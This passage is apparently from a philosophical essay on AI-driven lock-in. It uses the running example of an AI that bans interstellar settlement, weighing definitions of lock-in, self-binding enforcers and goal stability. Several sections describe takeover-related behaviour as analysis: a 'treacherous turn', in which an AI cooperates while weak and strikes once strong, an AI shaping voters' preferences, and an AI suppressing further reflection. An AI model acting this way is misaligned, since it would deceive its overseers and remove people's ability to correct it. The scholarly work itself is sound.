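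The definition in *AGI and Lock-in* can handle this, because it concerns how things ultimately turn out. But MacAskill points out that there is no clear threshold for how much uncertainty has to disappear. On his reading, lock-in is just a large amount of predictable path-dependence, so he would rather talk about path-dependence.

His three conditions for persistent path-dependence correspond to the three quantities defined in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022). A feature's significance is its average value per unit of time, and its persistence is how long it lasts, so multiplying the two gives its total value. Contingency is the extent to which that value depends on a particular decision or event. If the ban makes the world worse by one unit a year for a million years, it does a million units of harm. But if a rival AI would almost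 certainly have imposed the same ban, very little of that harm is contingent on which AI won.

An effect can be large by these standards and still leave nearly all the uncertainty. Suppose the long-run future has a 50% chance of going well, and an early contest between two powers will change this to 60% if one side wins and 40% if the other does. Whoever wins, the entropy falls only from 1 bit to 0.97, so nobody would call the future locked in. Yet the outcome of the contest changes the chance of a good future by 20 percentage points, perhaps for as long as civilisation lasts. MacAskill reports that the term "lock-in" caused a lot of confusion when he was drafting the essay, and that it can make people underestimate how much they could achieve by changing the world's course. He now uses it only as a simplification for large amounts of path-dependence.

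MacAskill also states his own forecast in terms of value. He expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than human extinction or AI disempowering humanity. An event can reduce variance and entropy by very different amounts. If four equally likely futures are worth 0, 1, 99 and 100, and an event rules out those worth 0 and 100, entropy halves from 2 bits to 1. Variance falls by only 2%, because one of the remaining futures is terrible and the other is wonderful. If the event instead rules out the futures worth 0 and 1, entropy also halves, but the variance almost disappears.

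MacAskill's approach is better for deciding what to work on, because it counts small changes in the odds and gives more weight to outcomes that matter more. It is less useful for judging whether a particular state, such as the ban, will still exist in a million years. Two bans could have the same effect on the expected value of the future even if one is nearly certain to last and the other does much more harm each year but is likely to end early.

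### When the uncertainty falls gradually

A feature can gradually become more predictable. Finnveden and colleagues describe a group that starts by making society stable in general ways and becomes more confident about its values over hundreds of years of reflection. The values could end up highly stable without any sharp point at which they were locked in.

Arthur's main model makes the gradual fall easy to calculate. It has two equally common kinds of buyers, one that naturally prefers technology A and one that naturally prefers B. A's lead over B goes up or down by one with each purchase until one technology is more than 50 users ahead, as in the earlier example, and wins for good.

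At the start, each technology has a 50% chance of winning. A's chance rises to about 75% when it is 25 users ahead, about 89% at 40 ahead, and about 99% at 50 ahead, when one more purchase of A makes its victory certain. A forecaster who required a 95% chance before calling the market locked in would wait until A was 46 users ahead, while one who required 85% would do so at 36.

Both forecasters have the same information and agree about every probability, so their disagreement about the word does little harm as long as they report the numbers. It could do more harm in law or politics. A treaty that forbids "locking in" a policy would need to specify a threshold, or the parties could keep arguing about whether someone had broken it.

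### The society that has finished thinking

Finnveden and his coauthors concede that the prediction definition also treats very different histories alike. In one, a general who has just won a war quickly decides that nobody should leave the solar system, and has an AI built to enforce the ban. In another, all the people in the solar system debate for ten thousand years, work through every argument they can think of, and agree to stay. Their AI enforces the ban but would lift it if they changed their minds. The observer might give the ban a 97% chance of lasting in each case, and it would then count as locked in both times.

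Finnveden told Future Matters that the two kinds of case differ enormously in how desirable they are, and that his definition is "very much not up to the task" of separating good futures from bad ones. To do that, he would want finer categories of stability and governance. Some stability could be very good, such as in institutions that make it hard for a small group to seize power. He said the report examines extreme lock-in because it is unusually easy to analyse and shows what is feasible, and that the most important decisions may well be about less extreme cases.

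That is a fair reply, since lock-in can be defined without deciding whether it is bad. But the two societies also differ in how they would respond to a strong new argument for leaving. The ban would probably end in the society that had debated it, and the general's ban would continue. The overall forecasts match only because the first society has already considered nearly every argument there is. An observer who also reported the chance of the ban ending if a strong new argument appeared could distinguish the two societies without judging which was better. Finnveden and colleagues already allow for this distinction, since they say an institution can be stable in the face of some things and not others.

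The hyper-informed observer, having seen millions of similar civilisations, might have known from the beginning how a ten-thousand-year debate would end. There would then have been no notable uncertainty to lose, so by this definition the thoughtful society would never have locked anything in. The general's whim was probably harder to predict. The definition would then treat the two societies differently after all, but for a reason unrelated to open-mindedness.

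### A version that can be measured

Formation Research defines lock-in as a situation in which a feature of the world is stable for a long time, a definition based on Finnveden's wording in the interview. To make this measurable, the group counts a feature *x* as locked in if it stays constant from a time *t*₁ until a much later time *t*₂, within error bounds that researchers choose for each study. The Great Wall of China and the pyramids of Giza therefore count, even if some of their bricks and grains of sand have moved. Features such as values can't be measured directly, so researchers would need to find a measurable proxy.

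The group then judges separately whether a lock-in is positive, negative or neutral, which fits Finnveden's view that the definition shouldn't be expected to include this judgment. One of the group's neutral examples is the temperature of the Earth.

For the ban, *x* might be the number of people living beyond the solar system. A research station with 200 people around another star would break the lock-in if the error bound is zero, but not if it is 1,000 people. Researchers need to choose the bound before they look at the record, because otherwise they could make almost any history count as locked in or not.

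This version needs no hyper-informed observer. Anyone with good enough records can check it, but only afterwards. A ban that had a 1 in 10 chance of lasting a million years, and did so by luck, would count as locked in throughout. A ban with a 99.9% chance of lasting would not count if a freak accident destroyed the AI in its third year. People deciding in the first year whether to resist the ban therefore need a forecast. Formation Research defines "lock-in risks" as the probabilities that harmful features of the world will become stable for long periods, so estimating a lock-in risk means making such a forecast.

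## When an AI could end the state but will not

Two engineers each want to make the ban on interstellar settlement permanent. One builds an AI without the transmitter it would need to call off the patrols. The other includes the transmitter but gives the AI such a strong aversion to lifting the ban that no argument will ever outweigh it. If both engineers succeed, people who want to leave the solar system have the same prospects under either AI.

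Finnveden told Future Matters that he and his coauthors didn't use Ord's definition because of cases like these. Much of their account of how lock-in could happen depends on AI systems designed to have stable preferences. With such systems, he sees little reason to "strongly distinguish" not wanting to change something from being unable to change it.

The word "strongly" leaves room for some difference between the two bans, and they do have different weak points. A smuggled transmitter might end only the first ban, and a software fault that removed the aversion might end only the second. Finnveden's claim is also less plausible for an AI that keeps the ban only because it currently judges colonies to be dangerous, since ordinary evidence could change its mind.

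### Unwilling or unable

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that people are often in much the same position as the second engineer's AI. *Taking Ourselves Seriously* (Frankfurt 2005) argues that a rational person can't bring himself to do some things that he has the power and skill to do. David Hume claimed that reason doesn't forbid a man to let the whole world perish to spare his finger a scratch. Frankfurt replies that someone with that preference has made no logical mistake, but we would call him crazy because he is ready to make a choice that we could not make under any circumstances. Frankfurt calls such limits on the will "volitional necessities", and the acts they rule out "unthinkable". A person may even judge that he ought to do something and then find that he can't do it.

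*Volitional Necessity and Volitional Shift* quotes an earlier passage by Frankfurt on Martin Luther's "I can do no other". Luther knew that in one sense he was able to back down, because he had the power to do so, but he couldn't muster the will.

Frankfurt says that an unthinkable choice is not among a person's "genuine options", which supports Finnveden. But he doesn't see this as a loss of freedom. He thinks someone who wholeheartedly does what he wants, from motives he wants to have, is as free as a finite creature can hope to be, whatever caused him to be that way. The second engineer's AI could meet this standard. It also isn't always better for an agent to keep an open mind. For example, most people would rather live under an AI that found killing them unthinkable than under one that regularly considered it and decided against it.

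Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, instead proposes that a person is able to do something if and only if she would tend to succeed if she tried and didn't give up. He imagines a man called Bill who dumps his household rubbish by the road only because he is too selfish to bring himself to dispose of it properly. If his selfishness made Bill unable to behave better, and people have no duty to do what they are unable to do, then Bill would have no duty to stop dumping. Estlund thinks that is absurd, so he distinguishes being unable to will an act from being unable to do it. He adds that it would make no difference if everyone else were as selfish as Bill.

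By Estlund's test, the AI without a transmitter is unable to lift the ban, because it would fail if it tried, while the AI with the aversion is able to lift it, although it will never try. By the same test, a chess program doesn't have the option of writing a peace treaty, even though its computer can display text, because nothing the program does could count as trying to write one.

Estlund's test is harder to apply when an engineer can choose whether a limit is part of an AI's will or part of its equipment. Suppose a few lines of code delete any message that would lift the ban. If the engineer puts them in the radio, the AI can try to send the message but will fail, so it is unable to lift the ban. If she puts them in the part of the program that forms plans, the AI never tries, and the test might count it as able. The ban is equally secure either way, and it is hard to see why the inhabitants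 should care where she put the code. This seems to be the best argument for Finnveden's position.

Estlund also sets aside phobias, addictions and compulsions, and allows that some of these might really remove a duty. An engineered aversion may be more like a phobia than like Bill's selfishness. Another of Estlund's examples suggests a way to tell. Someone whose fear of heights keeps him from crossing a glass bridge to save a life may have a good excuse, but the excuse looks much worse if he could cross the same bridge to save a cat. If an AI can't bring itself to lift the ban for the inhabitants but would lift it at once to save its own spare parts, it is keeping the ban because of what it cares about, and its case is more like Bill's.

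In *Motivational limitations on the demands of justice*, David Wiens argues that, even on Estlund's account of ability, a defect in a person's motivation can limit what justice demands if he has made a good-faith effort to overcome it. Estlund (2015), in *Reply to Wiens*, defends his view that being unable to bring yourself to do something doesn't entail being unable to do it. Both may have a point about an AI that comes to regret its aversion and spends a thousand years failing to get rid of it, since it can't change what it wants but still has a working transmitter.

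We can avoid some of this dispute by splitting the chance that the AI ends the ban into two parts:

*P*(the AI ends the ban) = *P*(it tries) × *P*(it succeeds, if it tries)

Suppose the AI without a transmitter has a 50% chance of trying and, if it tries, a 2 in a million chance of succeeding, perhaps by improvising a radio. The AI with the aversion has a 1 in a million chance of trying and is certain to succeed if it does. Each has a 1 in a million chance of ending the ban. Finnveden's definition depends on this overall chance, while Estlund's notion of ability depends only on the chance of success if the AI tries.

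### The AI's view of its own choice

Suppose an AI with no special aversion to lifting the ban is deciding whether to lift it this year. A well-informed observer gives a 97% chance that it will keep the ban. It is less clear what the AI should believe about its own choice while it is still deciding.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues that an agent can't deliberate about an act as something under its control and also predict whether it will do it. Suppose the AI prefers to keep the ban, and someone offers it a ticket that pays 100 credits if it keeps the ban. At any price below 100, the AI does best by buying the ticket and keeping the ban, so the ticket's fair price is 100. If betting prices measure degrees of belief, the AI must be certain that it will keep the ban. But Levi holds that an agent can choose only among options it regards as serious possibilities.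 The AI would then have only one option, and principles of rational choice would have nothing to rule out.

Levi avoids this result by denying that agents should use such probabilities while they deliberate. He says the probabilities are useless for making the decision, but not that having them is incoherent.

The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz objected that an agent might hesitate to buy the ticket because it doubts that it would keep the ban afterwards. Levi replies that an agent with such doubts is predicting its own behaviour, as a bookmaker might, instead of treating the choice as under its control.

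In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek argues that agents may assign probabilities to their own options. Someone choosing what to drink with dinner is uncertain what he will choose, and probability is our best theory of uncertainty. He can sensibly judge that he is more likely to have red wine than a shot of petrol. Hájek also describes someone who forecasts what an agent will do and then discovers that he is that agent. Suppose the AI reads a file about an unnamed ruler, puts the chance that the ruler will keep its ban at 97%, and then learns that the file is about itself. Hájek would find it odd if the AI's estimate then vanished.

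That does seem odd, though the AI has also learned that it can make the estimate wrong. Katia Vavova argues in *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016) that Hájek overlooks the most plausible version of the view he attacks. She says the dispute is about whether people can rationally consider evidence about what they are likely to do while they are deliberating. Liu and Price, in *Heart of DARCness*, think the view has a valid core and that some of the apparent disagreements are about terminology.

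For the ban, it is enough that a forecast of the AI's choice isn't a reason for the AI to make that choice. The 97% figure is evidence about what the AI will choose, not about whether colonies are dangerous, so the AI would be making a mistake if it read the figure and stopped considering the question.

Hájek notes that the supposed problem arises only for the agent making the choice, so outsiders may be able to forecast the choice while the agent is still making it. The AI can therefore be right to treat the question as open while an observer is right to expect the ban to stay. The inhabitants should base their plans on the observer's forecast.

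Outsiders may also be limited in what they can predict. Askell (2019), in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, considers the claim that a free agent's choice can't always be predicted, even by someone who has full information and knows that the agent doesn't choose at random. One possible case is an AI that hears the observer's forecast and dislikes being predictable, so it lifts the ban if the forecast gives at least a 50% chance that the ban will stay, and otherwise keeps it. Any forecast the observer announces will then be wrong. A secret forecast could still be right, so the prediction definition should assume that the AI never hears from the observer.

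### Planning around its own later choices

Levi's argument applies only to what an agent is choosing now. The AI can still forecast what it will do in fifty years, but philosophers disagree about whether it should treat that forecast as fixed when it decides what to do today.

The standard example comes from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's paper *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986). As Estlund retells it, Professor Procrastinate has a duty to accept and write a book review. He could write it, but if he accepts, he will put it off and never finish. Actualists such as Jackson and Pargetter say he ought to decline, because they judge an option by what will actually happen if he takes it. Possibilists say he ought to accept, because he could accept and write the review. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* describes the issue as whether facts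 about how an agent would freely act help determine its obligations.

Suppose the AI thinks it would be best to lift the ban and leave the new colonies alone, which it values at 100. Keeping the ban is worth 0. The worst outcome, at −1,000, is that it lifts the ban, loses its nerve fifty years later and destroys the colonies. If it puts the chance of losing its nerve at 90%, the expected value of lifting the ban is

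0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × (−1,000) = −890

An actualist AI would lift the ban only if the chance that it would then fail to leave the colonies alone was below about 9%. It might repeat this calculation every century for a million years. Each time, it would be able to end the ban and would think that lifting it and leaving the colonies alone was the best course, but it would never trust itself to do both.

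A possibilist could object that the AI is treating its own loss of nerve as something outside its control, even though the AI itself will decide whether to attack. Bill could similarly excuse his dumping of rubbish by predicting that he will continue.

Jackson and Pargetter separate evaluating options from choosing which options to consider. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes them as saying that the right set of options depends on exactly which question we want answered. They would answer no if asked whether the AI ought to lift the ban, but yes if asked whether it ought to lift the ban and leave the colonies alone. Estlund takes no side between actualists and possibilists, but he agrees that such answers don't contradict each other. Having steak and steak sauce is good, but it doesn't follow that having the sauce is good, because you may not be having steak.

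Actualism seems better for this decision, because the colonists would die if the AI attacked them, even if it could easily have held back. But the AI should treat its later behaviour as fixed only if it can't change that behaviour now. It might be able to lift the ban and also destroy the weapons it would use against the colonies, so an AI that doesn't trust its later self has a reason to bind itself.

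### What makes a commitment bind

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that nobody can be bound to himself, because whoever can bind can also release. He concluded that a sovereign isn't subject to the civil laws, since he can repeal them whenever he likes. The AI in the running example is in the same position, because it made the ban and can lift it with one order, however firmly it intends to keep it.

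A company can release itself in the same way. The AI developer Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped this pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor (2026) reported the change in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic could make this change because it had written the pledge and kept the power to rewrite it. The pledge was evidence of the company's intentions, but it didn't prevent the company from acting otherwise.

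Later writers asked how an agent could give up the power to release itself. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained why it can help to have fewer options. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so an enemy who sees the bridge burn has good reason to believe the army will fight. The main example in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), by the political theorist Jon Elster, is Homer's Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Elster thought that binding yourself has to set up a causal process in the outside world, so making a firm decision doesn't count. Ulysses relied on his crew as well as the rope, since they had orders to tie him tighter if he begged them to let him go.

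An AI that merely intends to continue a ban has done nothing to lock it in. An observer may be nearly certain that the AI will continue the ban, but the AI can still end it as easily as it could on the first day.

An AI could also modify itself so that its goals are to keep the ban and never to change either goal. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* suggests that people will probably be able to choose their own preferences precisely, and that some of these preferences might include a desire to keep them. For example, a person might choose to want to obey a religious teacher and to want to keep that preference. Frankfurt thinks ordinary caring is already a little like this, because someone who cares about a thing wants to go on wanting it. But an AI that still has the tools it used to modify itself can reverse the change, even though it doesn't want to. To lose that ability, it would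 have to destroy the tools and make sure that it couldn't rebuild them. Whether its new goals would last is a further question.

It is hard to say whether self-modification meets Elster's condition. The AI's will is stored in physical memory, so rewriting that memory changes the physical world, but doing so is also just the AI changing its mind by unusual means.

The AI could instead build an independent enforcer. MacAskill describes how a dominant power might do this to preserve a constitution. It would build an AGI with the goal of enforcing the constitution and give it the power to do so, for example by designing all military and police robots to obey its rulings. It would store copies of this AGI in several places and periodically reload the original to check that the working versions had kept their goals. Two countries could enforce a treaty in a similar way if each could verify that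 the other's military and law-enforcement AIs were loyal to the treaty. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden and coauthors, similarly suggests that rivals could jointly design AI systems to enforce a compromise, which could solve the problem of neither side trusting the other to keep its word.

The AI in the running example would have to give up some of its uncontested power to bind itself this way. If it could switch the enforcer off, the enforcer would be no different from any other patrol craft. The enforcer has to be strong enough to defeat the AI if the AI tries to lift the ban.

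The enforcer might also change its mind. Suppose the ban ends only if the AI and the enforcer both want it to end in the same century. Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wanting this in any given century, independently of the other and of what it wanted before. If the AI could act alone, it would have a 99.995% chance of lifting the ban at some point in a million years. If it needs the enforcer's agreement, the chance is about 1%. But if the enforcer is a copy of the AI and hears the same arguments, the two will probably change their minds together, and the AI will have bound itself much less than it thinks.

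Once the AI has built an enforcer, the inhabitants can no longer end the state just by persuading the AI, which had been their best hope. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster stressed that people who write constitutions often bind others rather than themselves. Similarly, the AI might build the enforcer to protect itself against a bad decision, but doing so also forces the inhabitants to stay near the Sun.

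### A ban that only a vote can end

An agent can bind itself against most changes and still deliberately leave one way out. For example, Finnveden and colleagues describe an institution that only voting or moral reflection could change. They also suggest that groups who don't yet know what they want might create conditions for deliberation that are secure against everything except the results of that deliberation. This might require some of the same methods as locking in something more specific.

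For such an arrangement to be conditionally stable, the probability that the ban ends must be very low if nobody has used the permitted way out and high if someone has.

Suppose the inhabitants will hold one vote, and the AI has committed to lifting the ban if two thirds of them ask it to. It has a 99% chance of honouring such a vote and a 1 in a million chance of lifting the ban without one. If the chance of a two-thirds majority is 50%, the ban has a 49.5% chance of ending. If the chance of that majority is 1 in 1,000, the ban has about a 0.1% chance of ending. In both cases, the chance that the ban ends depends almost entirely on how the inhabitants are likely to vote.

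But a vote is a real way out only if the AI doesn't control the result. If the AI designed every voter to love the Sun, it could count the votes honestly without any risk to the ban.

If the way out depends on named people, it can be lost when they die. Suppose the AI will lift the ban if a majority of twelve trustees tell it to, and the trustees have no successors. Once fewer than seven trustees are left, the ban becomes stable against everything, even though the AI hasn't changed. Storing the trustees' minds so that somebody could still consult them might prevent this.

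Further reflection is the hardest exception to define, because the AI has to distinguish a good reason to change its mind from a fault in its reasoning. *AGI and Lock-in* discusses using a completely reset version of the AI, with its original values, to judge difficult questions. The institution could also restart several copies, explain the question to each one differently, and have them discuss it. If a new argument for lifting the ban convinces the AI and also convinces the copies, that is some evidence that the argument didn't just exploit a fault the AI had developed over time. However, they could all share a flaw in their original design.

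The paper also considers the much more cautious approach of preventing all reasoning that might plausibly change the institution's values, even if this halts progress in philosophy. An AI that did this could claim that its ban was open to further reflection while preventing that reflection.

### From no exit to an exit under review

The ban could take any of the following forms, listed roughly from most closed to most open. A more closed form wouldn't necessarily last longer. An AI that honestly reviews the ban every year might keep it for a million years because it always reaches the same conclusion, while patrols that nobody can recall might break down within 300 years. The running example, as first described, fits either the fifth or the seventh form, depending on whether the AI ever reconsiders.

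1. No exit exists. The AI has built patrols that accept no further orders and has then destroyed itself. Nobody can defeat the patrols.
2. An exit exists, but nobody can reach it at a cost they could pay. The patrols would obey a stop code, but nobody alive knows it and it is too long to guess.
3. The exit needs the consent of an enforcer that its maker designed to refuse. The AI now wants to lift the ban, but the enforcer it built is stronger and won't let it.
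4. The AI could send the order but can't bring itself to. It has an aversion that no argument will outweigh, and it doesn't want to lose that aversion.
5. The AI could send the order and might come to want to, but it has stopped thinking about the matter. A good argument could change its mind if somebody got it to listen.
6. The exit opens if people other than the AI ask for it. The AI will lift the ban if two thirds of the inhabitants vote to end it, and it doesn't interfere with how they vote.
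7. The exit is open and under active review. Every year, the AI studies whether colonies would still threaten peace and hears from the people who want to leave, and it will send the order if it finds that the danger has passed.

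## How a state can change while the AI's goals stay the same

An AI that bans interstellar settlement only to keep the peace may later lift the ban even though its goals have not changed.

A fixed goal gives the AI a fixed ranking of outcomes, such as a long peace above a short one. To get from the ranking to an action, the AI also has to work out what each action would probably lead to. At time *t*, it chooses

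the action *a* in *A*ₜ with the highest E[*U* | *a*, *I*ₜ]

*U* is the value the AI gives to an outcome, *A*ₜ is the set of actions it can carry out at time *t*, and *I*ₜ is everything it knows at that time, including its circumstances and how much time it has left. Fixing the AI's goal fixes only *U*, so *A*ₜ and *I*ₜ can still change, and the best action may change with them.

### A ban that is worth keeping until year 14

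Suppose the ban does 5 units of harm a year by frustrating people who want to leave. A war with distant colonies would do 1,000 units of harm, and it can happen only if there is no ban. Without a ban, the chance of war would be 2% in year 0, when the AI takes power, and would fall by a tenth each year, perhaps because old rivalries are fading. The AI wants to minimize expected harm.

In year 0, going without the ban would do 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 units of expected harm, while the ban does only 5, so the ban is much better. The two options are equally bad when the chance of war is 0.5%. The chance in year *t* is 2% × 0.9ᵗ, which is 0.508% in year 13 and 0.458% in year 14. The expected harm without the ban therefore falls from 5.08 units in year 13 to 4.58 in year 14, so the AI lifts the ban in year 14.

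If we treat each year's risk separately, this plan causes about 116 units of expected harm: 70 from fourteen years of the ban and 46 from the small chances of war in all the years afterwards. Lifting the ban at once would cause 200, and keeping it for a million years would cause 5 million.

Some changes to these numbers matter much more than others. If a war would be ten times as bad, the ban lasts until year 36. But if the chance of war stops falling at 0.6%, the ban is worth keeping forever. Even someone who could prove that the AI's goal would never change couldn't tell whether the ban would last fourteen years or a million without knowing where the chance of war stops falling.

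### Waiting to learn more

So far, we have assumed that the AI knows exactly how dangerous colonies are. In that case, it would lift the ban in year 14 even if it could never call the settlers back, because the danger only falls and it would have no reason to regret letting them go. If the AI is uncertain about the danger, it may have a reason to wait longer.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, examined decisions of this kind. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates their model using a tract of land that someone can preserve or develop in each of two periods. Nobody can undo development, so an owner who develops the land in the first period is "locked into development in the second". The owner doesn't yet know the second-period benefits but will learn them before the second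 choice. Writing *P* and *D* for the second-period benefits of preserving and developing,

E[max(*P*, *D*)] ≥ max(E[*P*], E[*D*])

The left side is the owner's expected payoff from choosing after finding out, and the right side is the best expected payoff from choosing beforehand. The difference is never negative, whether or not the owner dislikes risk. Economists call this difference the option value, or quasi-option value, of not developing yet.

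For the AI, letting settlers go is the irreversible step. Suppose its estimate for year 14 averages two possibilities, a 77% chance that the danger has vanished and a 23% chance that it is still 2% a year. The AI will learn from a study by next year which is true. If it lifts the ban now, the expected harm is 4.6 units in each of the two years, or 9.2 in total. If it waits, the ban does 5 units of harm this year, and the AI needs to keep it next year only if the danger is real, which adds an expected 0.23 × 5 units, for a total of about 6.2. The AI should therefore wait, although the ban now does slightly more harm each year than the expected war.

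If the AI could call the settlers back, it would do better to lift the ban at once and reimpose it if the study found a danger. Keeping the ban for another year would also be a mistake if the study had less than about a 12% chance of giving an answer, with these numbers. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, similarly explains that delay gains nothing if no further information will resolve the uncertainty.

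This limits how long an AI could defend the ban on grounds of caution. Perhaps people can only learn how distant colonies behave by having some. If so, the AI would learn nothing about them by keeping everyone at home, and might do better to allow one small colony and watch it.

Waiting can do irreversible harm too. The OECD gives the example of global warming, where society can't recover money spent on prevention but also can't easily undo the warming that happens while it waits. Under the ban, some of the people who want to leave will die before the study ends. The option value may also be small compared with everything else at stake. The OECD describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which Bulte and colleagues found that option value mattered considerably less than more ordinary questions, such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.

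### Doing more with more power

The AI's strength also affects the ban. Suppose that in year 5 the AI finishes a defence system that would cut the harm from a war to 100 units. The ban is then worth keeping only if the chance of war is above 5%, so the AI lifts the ban nine years early.

Greater strength can also make an AI behave much worse. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates with people while it is weak, then strikes without warning once it is strong enough and begins to reshape the world according to its own values. Those values may have been the same all along. For example, an AI that wanted to keep everyone near the Sun might let settlers leave for fifty years and even help build their ships, then ban settlement as soon as nobody could resist.

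An observer would learn very little from those fifty years. Suppose the observer starts out thinking the AI is equally likely to favour settlement or to be waiting until it can forbid settlement. If both kinds of AI would allow settlement while they were weak, the odds stay even no matter how long the observer sees the AI allow it. Evidence about how the AI reasons, or how it behaves when it believes it is already strong, would be more useful.

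A treacherous turn can happen without any plan to deceive. In Bostrom's example, an AI's final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first, the best it can do is answer questions helpfully, be pleasant and earn money. Later it becomes intelligent enough to realise that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. Under the ban, a peace-seeking AI might similarly discover a drug that makes people incapable of violence. It could then end the ban by letting everyone leave once they had taken the drug, which would horrify many of the people who had wanted the ban to end.

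In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) questions how often such behaviour would follow from an AI's goals. He distinguishes the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent would pursue power, and from the much stronger claim that it would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Similarly, an AI with several goals might not impose a ban even if the ban would serve one of them very well.

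That is a good reason not to assume that every AI would turn on people once it could. Thorstad's evidence that capable systems interpret their instructions sensibly is weaker. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons. This shows the model could recognise the problem, but an AI that was only cooperating until it became strong would have given the same answer.

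### Leaving a steady course near the end

The time left can change the best action even if the AI's strength and knowledge stay the same. Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow studied an example in the mid-twentieth century: the fastest way to build up an economy's capital. Trélat and Zuazua (2025) recount in *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond* that the three economists compared this problem to driving near a fast toll road, or turnpike. On a short trip, the minor roads may be quicker. If the start and the destination are far enough apart, "it will always pay to get on to the turnpike", even though neither is on it.

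Many long-range planning problems have solutions of this kind. The best plan moves quickly to some steady state, stays close to it for most of the time, and leaves near the end. For a class of problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, Trélat and Zuazua prove a limit on how far the plan can be from the steady state at time *t*:

distance at *t* ≤ *C* × (*d*₀ + *d*₁) × (*e*^(−*νt*) + *e*^(−*ν*(*T*−*t*)))

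*T* is the length of the plan, *d*₀ and *d*₁ are the distances of the required start and finish from the steady state, and *C* and *ν* are constants that don't depend on *T*. If *ν* is 0.1 a year, the last bracket falls from about 1 at the start to less than 0.0001 after a century, and stays below that until a century before the end. In a million-year plan, the first and last centuries make up 0.02% of the time.

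Suppose the AI's goal is for the largest possible fleet to leave for other stars on the millionth anniversary of its taking power. It may do best to ban every earlier departure, because it needs the people and materials to build factories that will later build the ships. It would switch the factories to shipbuilding only near the end. The ban could then last a million years, less a few decades of preparation, and the AI would be working towards settlement the whole time.

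Someone who looked only at the middle of the plan couldn't tell this AI from one that wanted people to stay forever. Faulwasser and Grüne (2020) say in their overview, *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control*, that optimal plans stay near the steady state until they "may" finally depart. Whether they depart depends on whether there is a reason to finish somewhere else. Trélat and Zuazua expect the solution to settle at the steady state when a plan has no end date. So it matters whether the AI's goal includes a date when we're predicting whether a long, steady ban will end.

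Choices about war and settlement probably don't fit the equations behind this theorem, and Trélat and Zuazua prove only a local version for more general systems. But the theorem still shows that stability for nearly all of a plan doesn't imply stability at the end.

### Waiting for a colder universe

*That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) describes the longest wait that anyone has seriously proposed for an unchanged goal. To explain why we see no aliens, the paper suggests that old civilisations may be "aestivating", as animals do when they sleep through a hot summer.

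The argument relies on the fact that erasing one bit of information at temperature *T* uses at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. A given amount of energy therefore allows more erasures in colder surroundings. The radiation that fills space is cooling as the universe expands. In about 1.4 trillion years, it will reach a minimum temperature, at which each unit of energy could allow roughly 10³⁰ times as many erasures as today. A civilisation that wants to do as much computing as possible should therefore gather resources and wait until much later to use them. The gain from waiting stops growing once the temperature reaches its minimum, so the civilisation then has a reason to start.

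An AI with this goal would have a reason to ban interstellar settlement, because settlers would use up fuel while the universe was still warm. The ban could last more than a million times as long as the million years in the running example, and the AI would then lift it or start consuming everything itself. Sandberg and colleagues also give an earlier possible starting point, in about 270 billion years, when quantum effects rather than temperature would begin to limit error correction.

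The AI would need to care almost as much about the distant future as about the present. If it discounted future value by one part in a billion each year, value 1.4 trillion years away would have a weight of about 1 in 10⁶⁰⁸, and a 10³⁰-fold gain would be far too small to make up for that. Sandberg and his coauthors expect advanced civilisations to discount very little, partly because a civilisation that paused its thinking wouldn't experience the wait.

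Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that the physics doesn't support waiting. Correcting errors in a computation produces disorder, or entropy, which has to go somewhere. They say Sandberg and colleagues implicitly assumed it must go into the background radiation, but many other things in the universe could absorb it. If one body is hotter than another, for example, an engine between them can power the correction and put the entropy into the colder body. This uses up one bit of order for each bit of error, whatever the temperature of the background radiation, so a civilisation loses nothing by doing it now. It would have a reason to wait only after it controlled all the matter it could reach and had used up all such differences within it.

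The objection seems strong, because the original argument depends on the background radiation being the only place for the entropy to go. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that their model is crude and leaves out several features of the real, expanding universe. Even if they are right, an AI with this goal might still change what it does. It would compute freely now, and might stop and wait once it had used up the matter within its reach.

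The disagreement also shows how much an AI's behaviour can depend on its beliefs. An AI that accepted the first paper might leave the stars alone for hundreds of billions of years. If it then read the second, it might start using them immediately. Bennett and colleagues argue that the cooling of the universe gives a civilisation an extra reason to take control of as much of it as possible, so the AI could go from being dormant to expanding as fast as it could without any change in its goals.

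### Goals that include a stopping condition

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* allows for goals that specify when the AI should stop. An AI might want to keep people near the Sun until the year 10,000, or until they have lived together for a thousand years without a war. When the condition is met, the AI stops keeping them there because its goal requires it to stop.

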